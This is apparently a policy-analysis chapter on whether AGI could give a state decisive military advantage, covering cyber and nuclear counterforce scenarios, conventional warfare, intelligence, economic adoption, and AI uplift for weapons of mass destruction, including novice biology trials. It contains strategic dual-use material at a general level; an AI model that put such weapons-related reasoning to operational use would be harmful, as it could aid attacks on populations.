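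Still, the attacker cannot always tell which flaws the victim has quietly closed. James Fearon, a political scientist, discusses this kind of doubt in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). If both sides have penetrated each other's systems, neither can be sure that its own will work when needed, and that uncertainty may discourage both from starting a conflict. He is more worried about a one-sided advantage. A state that could find all its rival's intrusions while disabling the rival's command and surveillance systems would have a large advantage in a conventional war, at least for a short time. Fearon does not know whether this is realistic.

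On present evidence, a cyber strike meant to leave the United States unable to respond to anything fails all three tests. The attacker could not be confident that it would work, American forces could retaliate by other means, and no one has explained what concession would follow. A cyber strike that opens a conventional attack could more plausibly pass them. For example, China might try to blind American forces in the western Pacific for the first four days of an invasion of Taiwan. It would need less confidence because a partial failure would harm it far less than a failed nuclear strike would. American forces would have only days to recover, and the troops landing on the island, helped by the malware, would produce the political result.

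That danger exists without AGI. Fearon notes that American assets in the region are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles. He proposes backup communications, secure control systems, and launchers that can move, hide and disperse. These measures would help against attacks with or without AI.

### The case for nuclear disarmament by force

Any claim that AI will bring total dominance must account for nuclear weapons. A country with second-strike capability can still destroy its opponent's cities, even if it is behind in every other area. In a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment argued that AI's ability to confer dominance will remain limited as long as that capability survives.

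Aschenbrenner (2024), an investor whose essay on superintelligence became influential in Washington, predicted that superintelligence would bring "a decisive economic and military advantage". Amadori and colleagues quote him as saying this advantage would hold "even against nuclear deterrents". He expected better sensors and targeting to improve missile defense dramatically, and robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for every missile an opponent could fire. He thought a lead of only months could be enough.

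*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes ways AI might overcome nuclear deterrence. AI might make the oceans "transparent", so that submarines can no longer hide in them. It might also track mobile missile launchers on land, or improve missile defense enough to stop any missiles the attacked country still managed to fire. The paper distinguishes dominance below the nuclear level, which leaves the rival's deterrent intact, from a "strategic monopoly", in which no rival can hold the leader back.

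The most detailed engineering version of the argument is pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a self-published essay that therefore carries less authority than the other sources. It imagines that in the 2030s AI does most of the design work on new military systems and greatly reduces their cost. In peacetime, most of a country's arsenal sits in places the attacker knows: silos, ports, airfields, and the garrisons where Russia and China keep their mobile launchers. Only a handful of submarines are hidden. A surprise attack would therefore have to find those submarines, hit everything else before leaders could order a reply, and intercept whatever survived. The essay estimates that a country with a sufficient lead in AI would need two to five years to build the systems for such an attack.

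Current missile defense is far from good enough for such a plan. According to the essay, the United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of stopping a missile. If four are fired at each incoming missile and their failures are independent, they stop it about 96% of the time. At that rate, the 44 interceptors can engage only eleven missiles, and the chance of stopping all eleven is about 63%. The essay's solution is roughly 100,000 interceptors in space, which only AI-driven production could make affordable.

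### Why Fearon and Geist doubt it

Fearon first objects that if people can assume AGI has any power that physics allows, no defense can work and there is nothing left to discuss. He prefers to ask what even a superintelligence could not do. For instance, it could not predict a coin toss made in a private room, because it would lack the necessary information. A navy that chooses its patrol routes at random can leave a rival's computers no pattern to learn, however powerful they are.

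Fearon argues that to escape nuclear deterrence, a state needs either a disarming strike that works or a nearly perfect defense. A disarming strike has to find and destroy submarines, road-mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores of weapons at the same time. Thousands of pieces of hardware and many people must all work as planned in an operation that nobody can rehearse. AI could run simulations, but every simulation rests on assumptions about the other side, and there are no real cases to check them against. Fearon doubts that AGI could even estimate the chance of success reliably.

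Edward Geist goes further in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), a book Fearon draws on. An attacker has to combine signals from many sensors into one picture of where every weapon is, a task known as sensor fusion. Geist argues from theoretical computer science that doing this well enough for a disarming strike may be beyond any physically possible computer. He adds that the defender can make it arbitrarily harder with decoys and other deception. Fearon reaches a similar conclusion more cautiously. The policy argument does not need Geist's stronger claim, because even if the problem is solvable in principle, an attacker could not be confident in a solution that no one can check before the war.

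AI can also help forces hide. An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute describes underwater drones that adjust their signatures to imitate a missile submarine, and AI that feeds false images into an enemy's surveillance. Russia and Ukraine already use large numbers of decoys that resemble real equipment on cameras, radar and heat sensors. According to the essay, any lead in this contest will probably be brief and hard to measure while it lasts.

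A missile defense also has to deal with weapons that don't arrive by missile, or that change course in flight. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo that steers itself, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defense. It started long before anyone had a perfect shield. Fearon passes on one possible response to a transparent ocean, which is to put missile submarines in large lakes such as Superior or Baikal, where an enemy's submarine hunters cannot follow.

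The attacker's preparations take time as well, because factories, launches and training are harder to speed up than design. An opponent would probably notice 100,000 interceptors going into orbit. It might need a decade to replace its submarine fleet, but it could move launchers out of their garrisons in days, and buy decoys or change patrol routes within months. The pimpale essay replies that the side with better AI will defeat each countermeasure faster than the other side can invent new ones. That may be true of designs, but it is less convincing for hardware, because the leading side has to replace a worldwide system each time its opponent makes a cheap change.

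### A hundred launchers

A calculation shows how much reliability a disarming strike needs. Suppose the victim has 100 launchers with one missile each, and the attacker destroys each launcher with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all of them is p¹⁰⁰.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance of destroying all 100 | Average number that survive |
|---|---|---|
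| 0.95 | 0.006 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.1 |
| 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Even if the attack had a 99% chance of destroying each launcher, which would be extraordinary against hidden and moving targets, it would more likely than not leave at least one missile. To be 99% sure of destroying them all, the attacker would need a failure rate of no more than one in 10,000 per launcher.

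The attacker also could not know that it had reached such a figure, because nobody can run even one realistic trial against another country's nuclear forces. It would need about 3,000 realistic trials in a row without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, and about 30,000 to show that it is below one in 10,000.

Optimists have three good replies to this arithmetic. The first is that the attacker's defenses can stop missiles that survive the strike. If the attacker destroys each launcher with probability 0.99 and its defenses then stop 90% of the surviving missiles, the chance that a given launcher gets a missile through falls to 0.001. The chance that nothing gets through rises to 0.90, as if the strike were only a tenth as likely to miss each launcher. Offense and defense that each look inadequate alone are therefore more dangerous together, so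 an assessor should estimate them jointly.

Some leaders might also accept losses. At 0.99 per launcher, the chance that no missiles survive is 37%, but the chance that no more than two survive is about 92%. The second figure is the relevant one for a leader willing to lose two cities. North Korea's experience suggests that very few leaders would accept that loss. Its arsenal is tiny beside America's, but Fearon credits it with making the country quite secure against invasion.

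Finally, small arsenals are much easier to destroy. With 20 launchers instead of 100, a 99% chance of destroying each one gives an 82% chance of destroying them all. Nuclear deterrence is therefore far more likely to survive AGI for the United States, which has weapons on land, at sea and in the air, than for a country with a few dozen missiles in known places.

### One flaw that reaches every launcher

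The calculation assumes that failures are independent, and a cyberattack could break that assumption. If all 100 launchers depend on the same command software, one flaw in it might disable them all at once. The number of launchers would then give no protection. Suppose the attacker has found such a flaw and it works with probability 0.8 (an invented figure). If it works, the whole force is out of action. If it doesn't, the attacker falls back on a physical strike that gets each launcher with probability 0.99. The chance of total success is:

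0.8 + 0.2 × 0.37 = 0.87

That is much higher than 0.37, and it shows why counting warheads can mislead. A force of 1,000 launchers with one shared weakness may be less secure than a force of 50 that share no weakness.

Fearon has two main answers. Nuclear command systems must already be largely isolated from outside networks, and a country that fears AI can isolate them further. Where the systems have to use radio, the country can combine strong encryption with random codes printed on paper, which an intruder cannot steal remotely because they are not stored on any computer. He would be surprised if clever engineers could not make these links impenetrable.

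He also points out that disabling a command system is usually temporary. The weapons still exist, and their owner will be working to restore contact with them. To make the result last, the attacker has to physically destroy the launchers or overthrow the government before the systems come back. The shared flaw gives the attacker hours in which nobody shoots back, but it does not reveal where the submarines are, so the attacker still has to find and hit every target.

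The attacker's own systems can also share flaws. A single error in its targeting software, or one decoy design that fools all its sensors, would spoil the strike everywhere at once. In the example above, an attacker who relied only on the flaw would have a 20% chance of facing all 100 launchers intact after revealing its hostile intent.

These answers are strong for a country that has already spread its weapons over different platforms and separated their command systems, but weaker for one that has only said it will. Fearon's conclusion applies to forces that are "well-postured", and many computer systems thought to be isolated have turned out to have a forgotten connection. He also concedes that he is not sure what could be done if AGI could brainwash or extort the people who run the command system, though he suspects that nuclear weapons would then be a minor part of the trouble.

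### What a successful strike would buy

Most discussions of decisive weapons end with the destruction of the enemy's forces. A state that wants to use such a weapon for coercion must also decide whether to reveal it. If it does, the rival may give in without a fight, but it may also start building decoys. If the state keeps the weapon secret, the rival won't adapt but will have no reason to concede, so the weapon is useful only if the state carries out the attack. Secrecy therefore helps the weapon pass the second test but makes the third harder to pass.

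Past nuclear advantages gave the United States less leverage than one might expect. Only the United States had the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949, yet the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin during that period. The Pimpale essay cites a secret 1983 American study that found, under generous assumptions, that a new missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. This prospect led to neither an American attack nor a Soviet surrender.

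Fearon explains the weak link between strength and results by comparing two contests. War between states without nuclear weapons resembles wrestling, where the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger one. AGI might make its owner far stronger, but it would not make the owner care more about Taiwan than China does.

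The auction does not rule out territorial losses. Fearon accepts that the first state to exploit AI on the battlefield might seize marginal territory, even from a nuclear power, if the victim does not value the land enough to risk nuclear war over it. For American allies on such territory, a weapon can be decisive even if it does not affect any state's nuclear forces.

### Real and believed capability

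Leaders act on what they believe a weapon can do, and they may be wrong about their own weapons or a rival's. A government might launch a disarming strike that it wrongly expects to succeed, then lose its cities to retaliation. It might also attack first because it wrongly fears that its rival could disarm it.

The atomic bomb left evidence that outsiders could collect. The Modern War Institute notes that American and British aircraft carrying paper filters picked up radioactive traces of the Soviet Union's first test in 1949, and some officials in Washington still refused to believe the test had happened. An AI system that can break into command networks leaves no such traces in the air. Its owner's statements are also weak evidence, because a government has reason to exaggerate the system's abilities when it wants to coerce a rival and to understate them when it wants to keep the rival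 from adapting.

An assessment should therefore keep separate estimates for the capability and for each side's beliefs about it. These are invented:

- There is a 2% chance that China could prevent American nuclear retaliation within ten years.
- There is a 10% chance that Chinese leaders will come to believe they could.
- There is a 40% chance that they will come to believe the United States could do it to them.

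The first figure is a reason to protect forces better, and the second is a reason to show Beijing that those forces would survive. The third may be a reason for American officials to show some restraint in what they claim, and the Modern War Institute suggests that they tone down talk of AI "Wunderwaffen" (wonder weapons). A single estimate of "the risk of a decisive weapon" would hide that the largest figure concerns fear of the United States.

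The estimate of real capability should rise if models succeed in tests that resemble the attack. AISI plans versions of Zero Energy in which the model starts outside the network as well as inside, and has said it will add active defenders to its ranges. Repeated success against a competent security team, on several dissimilar networks at once, would be much stronger evidence than anything published so far. For the nuclear case, the equivalent evidence would be repeated exercises in which new sensors find submarines whose crews know about the sensors and are trying to hide. Governments would almost certainly classify such results, so an outside assessor may have to infer them from what navies do next, such as suddenly buying large numbers of decoys.

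## Judging how it would shift military, intelligence and economic power

Pruet and colleagues argue that general-purpose technologies and long-run shifts in economic strength have often changed the balance of power more than particular weapons did. Their example is the marine chronometer, which began as an aid to commercial shipping. By letting sailors fix their longitude, it also brought European navies to countries that had been safe from them. Mitre's second problem, a systemic shift in power, is this kind of change. It happens gradually, and a state may fall well behind before its leaders notice.

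Defense planning adapts poorly to such shifts. According to Help Net Security's *Los Alamos researchers warn AI may upend national security*, planners have long relied on science and weapons programs advancing at compatible speeds, but a system designed to last 30 or 50 years may now lose its relevance much sooner. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times as fast. The field would then advance by a century's worth by 2040, before the last of twelve planned Columbia-class submarines was first deployed. The tenfold figure is an assumption, though the Los Alamos report does cite nearly 400,000 new stable compounds that AI helped find, a job that would once have taken more than a century. Someone would still have to make a compound and build a working sensor from it before it could threaten a submarine.

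RAND's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) is the most systematic attempt to work out how AI would change warfare. It covers the three military contests that Mitre listed for the Senate and adds a fourth, between attack and defense in cyberspace.

### Hiding against finding

The RAND team expects the fog of war to persist and perhaps thicken, because AI will help forces hide as well as find each other. To find forces, AI can combine satellite images, intercepted signals and radar returns faster than any team of analysts. To hide them, ScienceBlog's *Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes what the team calls "fog of war machines", programs that run a deception campaign continuously. They direct decoys, time troop movements for gaps in satellite coverage, generate false radio traffic,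 and sometimes reveal a real unit when that adds to the confusion. Famous past deceptions, such as the phantom armies before D-Day, often depended on talented amateurs.

Suppose (with invented numbers) that an army hides 20 real missile launchers among 180 decoys. The attacker's AI recognizes a real launcher 90% of the time and mistakes a decoy for a real one 10% of the time. It flags 18 launchers and 18 decoys, so if the attacker fires one missile at each, half hit decoys. With 980 decoys, it flags 18 launchers and 98 decoys, and about five missiles in six hit decoys. But an attacker with 116 missiles can still destroy 18 of the 20 launchers. An assessment should therefore score target-finding and ammunition together, because cheap decoys make the outcome depend more on how many missiles the attacker has.

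The RAND team agrees with Geist that no computer can be relied on to combine data from many sensors in time. That limit protects a fleet much less than it protects a nuclear arsenal. An attacker attempting a disarming nuclear strike has to find nearly every weapon, whereas an army trying to stop an invasion only has to find most of the landing ships, and approximate methods may be good enough for that.

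Better detection of targets most hurts the side that has to move in the open. Fearon guesses that AGI would favor the defense once more than one state has it, because attackers have to cross ground and expose themselves. In a war over Taiwan, better detection would endanger Chinese ships in the strait, but also American ships and aircraft coming to the island's aid, and large fixed bases cannot hide. New technology does not always favor the defender, however. Fearon credits early use of drones with helping Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, as well as with helping Ukraine hold off Russia. The United States can disperse its forces, buy decoys, and rehearse deception against its own best AI so that commanders learn in peacetime which tricks still work.

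### Precision against mass

The United States has for decades bought small numbers of excellent and expensive weapons. An F-35 fighter costs about $80 million. The RAND team tests this habit with Lanchester's square law, a model of attrition from the First World War, in which a force's strength equals the quality of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. Take 300 advanced aircraft, each nine times as lethal as a cheap drone, against 950 of the drones:

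9 × 300² = 810,000, and 1 × 950² = 902,500

By the same equations, the drones win and about 300 of them survive, although they lose more than two for every advanced aircraft they shoot down. The factor of nine comes from 1945, when Germany's Me 262 jet had roughly that advantage over the American P-51D Mustang. The RAND team suggests that no side is likely to do much better against a sophisticated opponent.

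AI changes the result by making aircraft cheaper. A robotic aircraft needs no life support or trained pilot, and a military can store it for years like a missile. The RAND team estimates that China's crewed J-20 would cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie. At that ratio, 950 drones cost as much as about 200 advanced aircraft, so the winning drone force would also cost a third less than its opponent. With equal budgets, the advanced aircraft would have to be about 22 times as lethal (4.7²) to match the drones.

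This result depends on squaring the numbers, which assumes that every aircraft can fire at any enemy. If limited range or poor communications means that only a few can fight at a time, strength grows only in proportion to numbers. The comparison is then 2,700 against 950, and the better aircraft win easily. Distances in the Pacific are long, and a drone that cannot reach the battle adds nothing, however cheap it is. So the first step in assessing a claim that larger numbers would give an advantage is to establish how many of the weapons could fight at once.

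Where large numbers do give a military advantage, they favor whichever country can build in volume. China is the world's largest manufacturer, so the United States may lose ground unless it changes what it buys. The RAND team warns the Pentagon against adding so many costly features to every robot that it can't afford to lose any. Defending against an opponent's swarm requires jammers and interceptors that cost less than the drones they stop, as well as attacks on the swarm's depots and launch sites.

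### Centralized against decentralized command

Under mission command, senior officers set the objective and local units decide how to reach it. The RAND team expects this arrangement to survive AI, whether in the form of one brilliant system at headquarters that could direct everything or swarms that could decide for themselves, because a lack of information limits commanders more than a lack of brainpower. Headquarters and units at the front each know things the other does not. Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, start from the same difference and propose using AI to condense reports going up and distill guidance coming down.

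Most of the inequality, and much of the argument, depends on communications being imperfect, and China plans to disrupt them. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* describes a Chinese strategy of disrupting American decision networks with cyber, electronic and long-range strikes. It concludes that large central staffs are vulnerable and recommends smaller ones supported by AI. A military whose junior officers are used to deciding for themselves gains most when links fail, while one that waits for orders gains most when they hold. Analysts usually put the American military nearer the first type and China's nearer the second. The United States can guard against disruption by giving forward units AI that runs on their own equipment and exercising them without headquarters.

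Pruet and colleagues raise the possibility that a small improvement in planning could bring a sudden, large advantage, even if both sides have the same information. Some operations contain traps, which are moves that look attractive but turn out badly several steps later, as can happen when an army reorganizes its supply lines. If the harm appears at the sixth step, a side that can plan only five steps ahead will miss it, and an opponent that can plan eight steps ahead can set the trap. This would favor whoever has the best planning system and enough compute to run it. Nobody has yet shown that real campaigns reward deep planning in this way, since the effects of noise and chance also build up with every step. Keeping reserves and avoiding irreversible moves would help in either case.

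*Fighting with Data* (2026), from US Army War College Press, warns against treating speed as the goal. It expects the advantage to come from systems that expose uncertainty and leave people responsible, rather than from replacing military judgment with faster computation.

### What intelligence agencies would gain and lose

Intelligence agencies collect far more than their staff can read. AGI could read all of it, in every language, and could also try to deduce secrets from material that nobody thought to protect. For example, job advertisements, shipping records and electricity purchases might reveal a weapons program. Pruet and colleagues think AI may shorten the time for which anyone can keep a secret, but may also make an adversary's secrets harder to uncover. A research effort that once needed a test site could take place inside a small data center that reveals almost nothing to satellites.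 The United States publishes more about itself than China does, so the faster exposure of secrets probably hurts it more. Its agencies can prepare by having AI try to deduce American secrets from public data before adversaries do, to learn which ones are vulnerable.

Analysis would speed up as well. CSIS says AI already cuts the time for some decisions from days to minutes, and Pruet and colleagues report that AI now forecasts world events about as accurately as experts do. But it is hard to know when to trust a forecast. By the usual statistical standards, showing that a system is right 80% of the time rather than 70% takes about 150 forecasts with known outcomes. An agency can collect that many on elections or exports, but not on wars between great powers, so Fearon's objection to simulated disarming strikes also applies to forecasts of those wars.

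An opponent will also try to deceive the system. The methods the RAND team describes for the battlefield would work on analysts too, with forged documents in place of dummy launchers. If the opponent has a copy of the model, because the developer released the weights or somebody stole them, it can test forgeries on the copy until one works. An agency can reduce this risk by keeping some of its sources away from the model and comparing the model's answers with what those sources show.

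In counter-intelligence, the work of catching spies and protecting secrets, AI could flag employees who open unusual files. But a system with access to everything is also the best target for spies. ScienceBlog makes a similar point about cyber defense. The RAND team thinks AI could favor defenders by writing software with fewer flaws, but an adversary who takes over the AI that monitors a network has in effect taken over the network. The remedy, long applied to employees, is to limit each system's access to what its job requires.

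### Confident and wrong

The most serious danger for an intelligence agency may be its own staff relying on the same AI model. Suppose three analysts judge separately whether a rival is preparing an attack. Each is right 80% of the time, their errors are independent, and the odds beforehand are even. If all three say yes, the chance that they are right is about 98%. If they instead all pass on the answer of one AI model that is also right 80% of the time, they still agree, but the chance that they are right is only 80%. A president who hears that every agency concurs could not tell the two cases apart unless the assessment recorded which models and sources each agency had used.

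People also lose skills they stop using. *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence* (Warren, Menthe and colleagues, 2025) urges the Department of the Air Force to plan for this, for example by building datasets for training analysts. An agency could go further and have a second team answer some questions without AI. That is slow and expensive, so it makes sense mainly for judgments that could start a war.

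US intelligence agencies gave their public view in the 2026 Annual Threat Assessment, released on March 18. AI is a major subtheme of the assessment, which covers its use in combat and economic competition, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). In *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, Kozlowskyj (2026) interprets the document as treating AI, quantum computing and advanced semiconductors as the main components of national power, with China as the most prominent competitor. On this reading, the agencies' view of AI is closer to a broad shift in power than to a single weapon.

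The assessment has two weaknesses as a guide to AGI. It leaves out disinformation, although Fearon expects AGI to help small groups spread distrust until governments struggle to act. *ODNI Releases 2026 Threat Assessment* (Wang, 2026) also describes the assessment as covering threats over the coming year, which is a short window for a change that may take ten years.

### How capability becomes power

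CNAS proposes five mechanisms through which AGI could change the balance between the United States and China:

- It boosts economic growth and productive capacity.
- It lets one state consolidate influence over the global information environment.
- It provides new military capabilities.
- It goes wrong on a large scale, through misalignment or loss of control.
- It has political effects further downstream.

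The fourth is a way to lose power, so a state that leads in AGI could end up weaker than before. The fifth may be as important as any. A government that gained a richer economy but faced millions of angry unemployed workers might have less freedom to act abroad. CNAS recommends programs to soften the effects on society and preserve cohesion at home and among allies.

According to CNAS, AGI can produce power only if it can do specific valuable tasks at a cost that compares well with the alternatives. A hypothetical example shows how a capable system can fail the second condition. An analyst produces a report for $100. An AI system produces it for $30 of compute, but checking it takes $80 of a person's time, and one report in five has to go back to the analyst at $100. The average cost is $30 + $80 + $20, or $130, so the agency is better off without the system. If the system becomes reliable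 enough that a $20 check is sufficient and only one report in fifty goes back, the average cost drops to $52. A benchmark of peak ability could miss this improvement in reliability.

In their OpenAI paper, Pruet and colleagues approach the same problem from the technical side. For each of their three pathways, they identify the question whose answer would be most informative to governments: whether AI will greatly accelerate militarily important science, how differences in compute become differences in national power, and whether secrets will last. Their paper is more useful than CNAS's list for deciding what to measure, though the list is better for finding where power might come from.

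Two of the metrics the paper proposes are worth adopting whatever one thinks of AGI. National Inference Compute would measure the rate at which a country can run AI models of a given quality, and Compute Mobilization Latency would measure how long that capacity takes to become available after a government decides to redirect it. Suppose one country has four million chips and needs six months to turn them to military work, while its rival has one million and needs two weeks. In a month-long crisis, the rival would have more chips available for military work. OpenAI has an interest in persuading governments that computing capacity brings national power, but its paper also warns that a nation could weaken itself by investing too much in the wrong kind of AI.

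### Invention and adoption

The claim in Mitre's testimony that adoption matters more than invention comes from *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a 2010 book by the political scientist Michael Horowitz. Horowitz explains the spread of military innovations by how much they cost and how much an organization has to change to use them. Britain pioneered the aircraft carrier, but the United States and Japan used it most effectively. His argument leads to the idea of adoption capacity, which is the money, organization and skill a state needs to turn an invention into usable power.

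Jeffrey Ding, another political scientist, argues that the United States rose during the second industrial revolution because it had a broad base of engineers and spread machine technology widely through its economy, while Germany led in the science of chemistry. If AGI is like electricity, with uses across the whole economy, the country with the most people able to apply it will gain more than the country with the best laboratory.

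In a hypothetical example, State A invents a capability at month 0 and needs 60 months to adopt it, while State B invents it at month 7 but needs only 36 months. State B fields the capability at month 43, 17 months before State A, despite inventing it later.

However, AGI could speed up its own adoption. Unlike electricity, which could not redesign the factory, AGI could write the software, rewrite the manuals, train the operators and plan the purchases. If it shortens adoption time by the same proportion in both states, the example changes as follows.

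| Cut in adoption time | A fields at month | B fields at month | Who is first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 43 | B, by 17 months |
| 50% | 30 | 25 | B, by 5 months |
| 80% | 12 | about 14 | A, by about 2 months |

A overtakes B once AGI cuts adoption time by more than about 71%. The reply is therefore correct in principle, but it needs a very large effect. Half of adoption might be paperwork and software, which AGI could do ten times as fast, while the other half is factories, exercises and votes on budgets, which it cannot shorten. The total then falls by only 45%, and B still comes first by about six months. (A lead in invention of more than 24 months would also put A ahead, with no help in adoption at all. That is one reason the dispute over an intelligence explosion matters here.)

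Fearon gives reasons to think that militaries will still be slow to develop and adopt new weapons, even with AGI. A new weapon involves thousands of small decisions by people who want different things and hold information that others lack. AGI can suggest a better drone swarm, but it cannot make a service, a contractor and a congressional committee agree on one. Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, compared a military that cannot absorb AI to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. Fearon's argument would apply less to a force built from the start around robots and automated factories, because there would be fewer people to persuade. A state that feared defeat might also overrule those who remained.

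An assessor can start comparing countries' capacity to adopt AI by reading what their officers write. RAND (2026) compiled more than 100 articles from 16 journals affiliated with China's military, along with statements by senior officers, to judge how well that military was adopting AI. Such articles are good evidence of what worries their writers but poor evidence of what a brigade can do in the field. Exercises, contracts and the time between a first prototype and the hundredth unit are better evidence of that capability. Black, Eken and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic competition in the age of AI*, conclude that whether AI is a risk or an opportunity depends on how quickly and effectively a state adapts. Estimates of US adoption need the same scrutiny as estimates of China's.

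### Economic growth and the limits of what it buys

An economy that grows at 5% a year instead of 2% is about 34% larger after ten years (1.05¹⁰ ÷ 1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1.34). Its military gains less at first, because a force is built from many years' spending. If defense takes a constant share of income, total defense spending over the decade is only about 18% higher. If a rival starts growing at 5% three years after the leader, the leader ends up about 9% ahead and stays there. Under these assumptions, adopting AGI a few years late leaves a country with a lasting gap, but the gap does not keep widening.

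Some forecasts of growth are far higher. Pruet and colleagues cite an Epoch AI model in which AI doubles the world's productivity in three years, growth of about 26% a year, if AGI needs a training run only 2,500 times as large as the largest so far. At that rate, even a short delay would matter a great deal. But the result depends on the assumed size of the training run, and much of an economy consists of things that take time to build.

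Fearon argues that even massive growth would not give a country a meaningful military advantage over a nuclear-armed adversary, if advantage means the ability to turn wealth into conquered territory. An American economy 34% larger would not enable the United States to march on Beijing, nor would a larger Chinese economy endanger Washington. He therefore thinks that neither a decisive weapon nor a systemic shift is likely enough to justify an intensive arms race or a preemptive attack.

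The argument allows for gains against states without nuclear weapons and over marginal territory. For the United States, adoption therefore matters most to the conventional military balance around its allies. The argument also has little bearing on economic pressure. Germany's invention of the Haber-Bosch process freed its explosives makers from depending on natural saltpeter, and Pruet and colleagues list this among the changes that can slowly unsettle alliances. Researchers are now using AI to look for alternatives to rare earth elements, whose supply China dominates. If they succeed, China will lose a way to pressure American industry that its nuclear weapons cannot replace.

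## Assessing whether it would help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction

Fearon doubts that AGI would give one great power a usable advantage over another, and expects it to affect physical security more by giving individuals and small groups access to weapons of mass destruction. A state considering such weapons has to fear retaliation and, if the weapon is a disease, its spread to the state's own people, but a small group that wants as many deaths as possible may care about neither. Fearon writes that if AGI let people everywhere design, build and release a deadly contagious pathogen, more than one of the world's eight billion people would try.

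Most of the disagreement is about whether that condition holds. Mitre cautioned that know-how is not yet a weapon, but he also told the Senate that progress in related fields is making weapons easier to build. An assessor therefore has to check each stage between wanting a weapon and using one to see where AI removes a real barrier.

### Five barriers

A would-be attacker needs knowledge, materials, hands-on skill, and the means to produce enough of the weapon and deliver it. Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with an AI system than with other available tools, and it can be large at one stage and zero at another. Most of the public evidence concerns biology. A nuclear weapon needs material that governments guard and no model can supply. In chemistry, MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* reports that a drug-discovery system run in reverse produced 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours,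 but a list of molecules doesn't give an attacker all the knowledge needed to make a weapon.

The table uses invented figures for one person's chance of passing each barrier after passing the ones before it.

| Barrier | Without AI | With AI | With AI and strict control of materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| Materials | 10% | 10% | 2% |
| Hands-on skill | 5% | 10% | 10% |
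| Production | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Delivery | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| All five | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 6,250 | 1 in 31,250 |

If 100 people a year tried, AI would raise the yearly risk of an attack from 0.2% to 1.6%, and strict control of materials would bring it back to about 0.3%. Some people overestimate AI's effect because they hear that it quadruples knowledge and forget the other four barriers. Others conclude that nothing has changed because AI leaves one barrier unaffected, even though the overall chance here is eight times as high.

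The difficulty of producing and delivering weapons has probably prevented more attacks than a lack of knowledge has. Fearon notes that making an agent on an industrial scale and spreading it are separate problems from learning how to make it, and that the authorities are more likely to notice those activities. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, yet its biological attacks in the early 1990s caused no known casualties. Fearon singles out contagious agents because they spread by themselves, which would weaken both barriers. Experts disagree about whether anyone could design an effective pandemic pathogen.

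AI agents that carry out tasks by themselves could in principle help non-experts at several stages of building a weapon of mass destruction. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an agent has, on its own initiative, started a weapons project, bought biological materials or made a pathogen.

### Four people against five

The best evidence on hands-on skill comes from a randomized trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to attempt five tasks over eight weeks that together represent the work of producing a virus. They assigned 77 participants to use frontier models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The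 models ran without the safety filters that normally block dangerous requests.

The main measure was completion of a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed it, as did five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). One more success in the AI group would have made the rates almost equal, and two more would have put that group ahead. The 95% interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting success by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. The result is too imprecise to show whether the models were safe or dangerous.

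Hong and colleagues had planned for far higher success rates, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. A trial would need roughly 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% by the usual statistical standard, and about 1,600 in each group to detect a rise by a factor of 1.4.

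The factor of 1.4 comes from a later analysis in which the researchers pooled all five tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (Both intervals end at 2.62 by coincidence.) They put the probability that AI helped at all at about 85%. This estimate deserves more weight than the headline result because it uses more data, but less than it would if they had planned the analysis in advance. It also can't be multiplied across stages. Three tasks at 1.42 each would give 2.9, but the same statistical model gave 1.32 for the whole core sequence.

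The AI group also got further. On 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more of its members succeeded, and in growing cells, the task where AI seemed to help most, they succeeded about six days sooner. That matters if the main effect of AI is to get people past the discouraging early steps. The trial could not measure whether AI leads more people to try, because it recruited and paid its participants. It also supplied the laboratory and materials and did not require anyone to combine the separate tasks into one project, so it offers no evidence about most of the other barriers.

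### Is practical skill still the limit?

The same generation of models made a much larger difference on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The groups were small (ten people without scientific training and 47 with it). Still, the fourfold gain on a computer and the doubtful gain in laboratory work suggest that AI lowers the knowledge barrier much more than the practical one.

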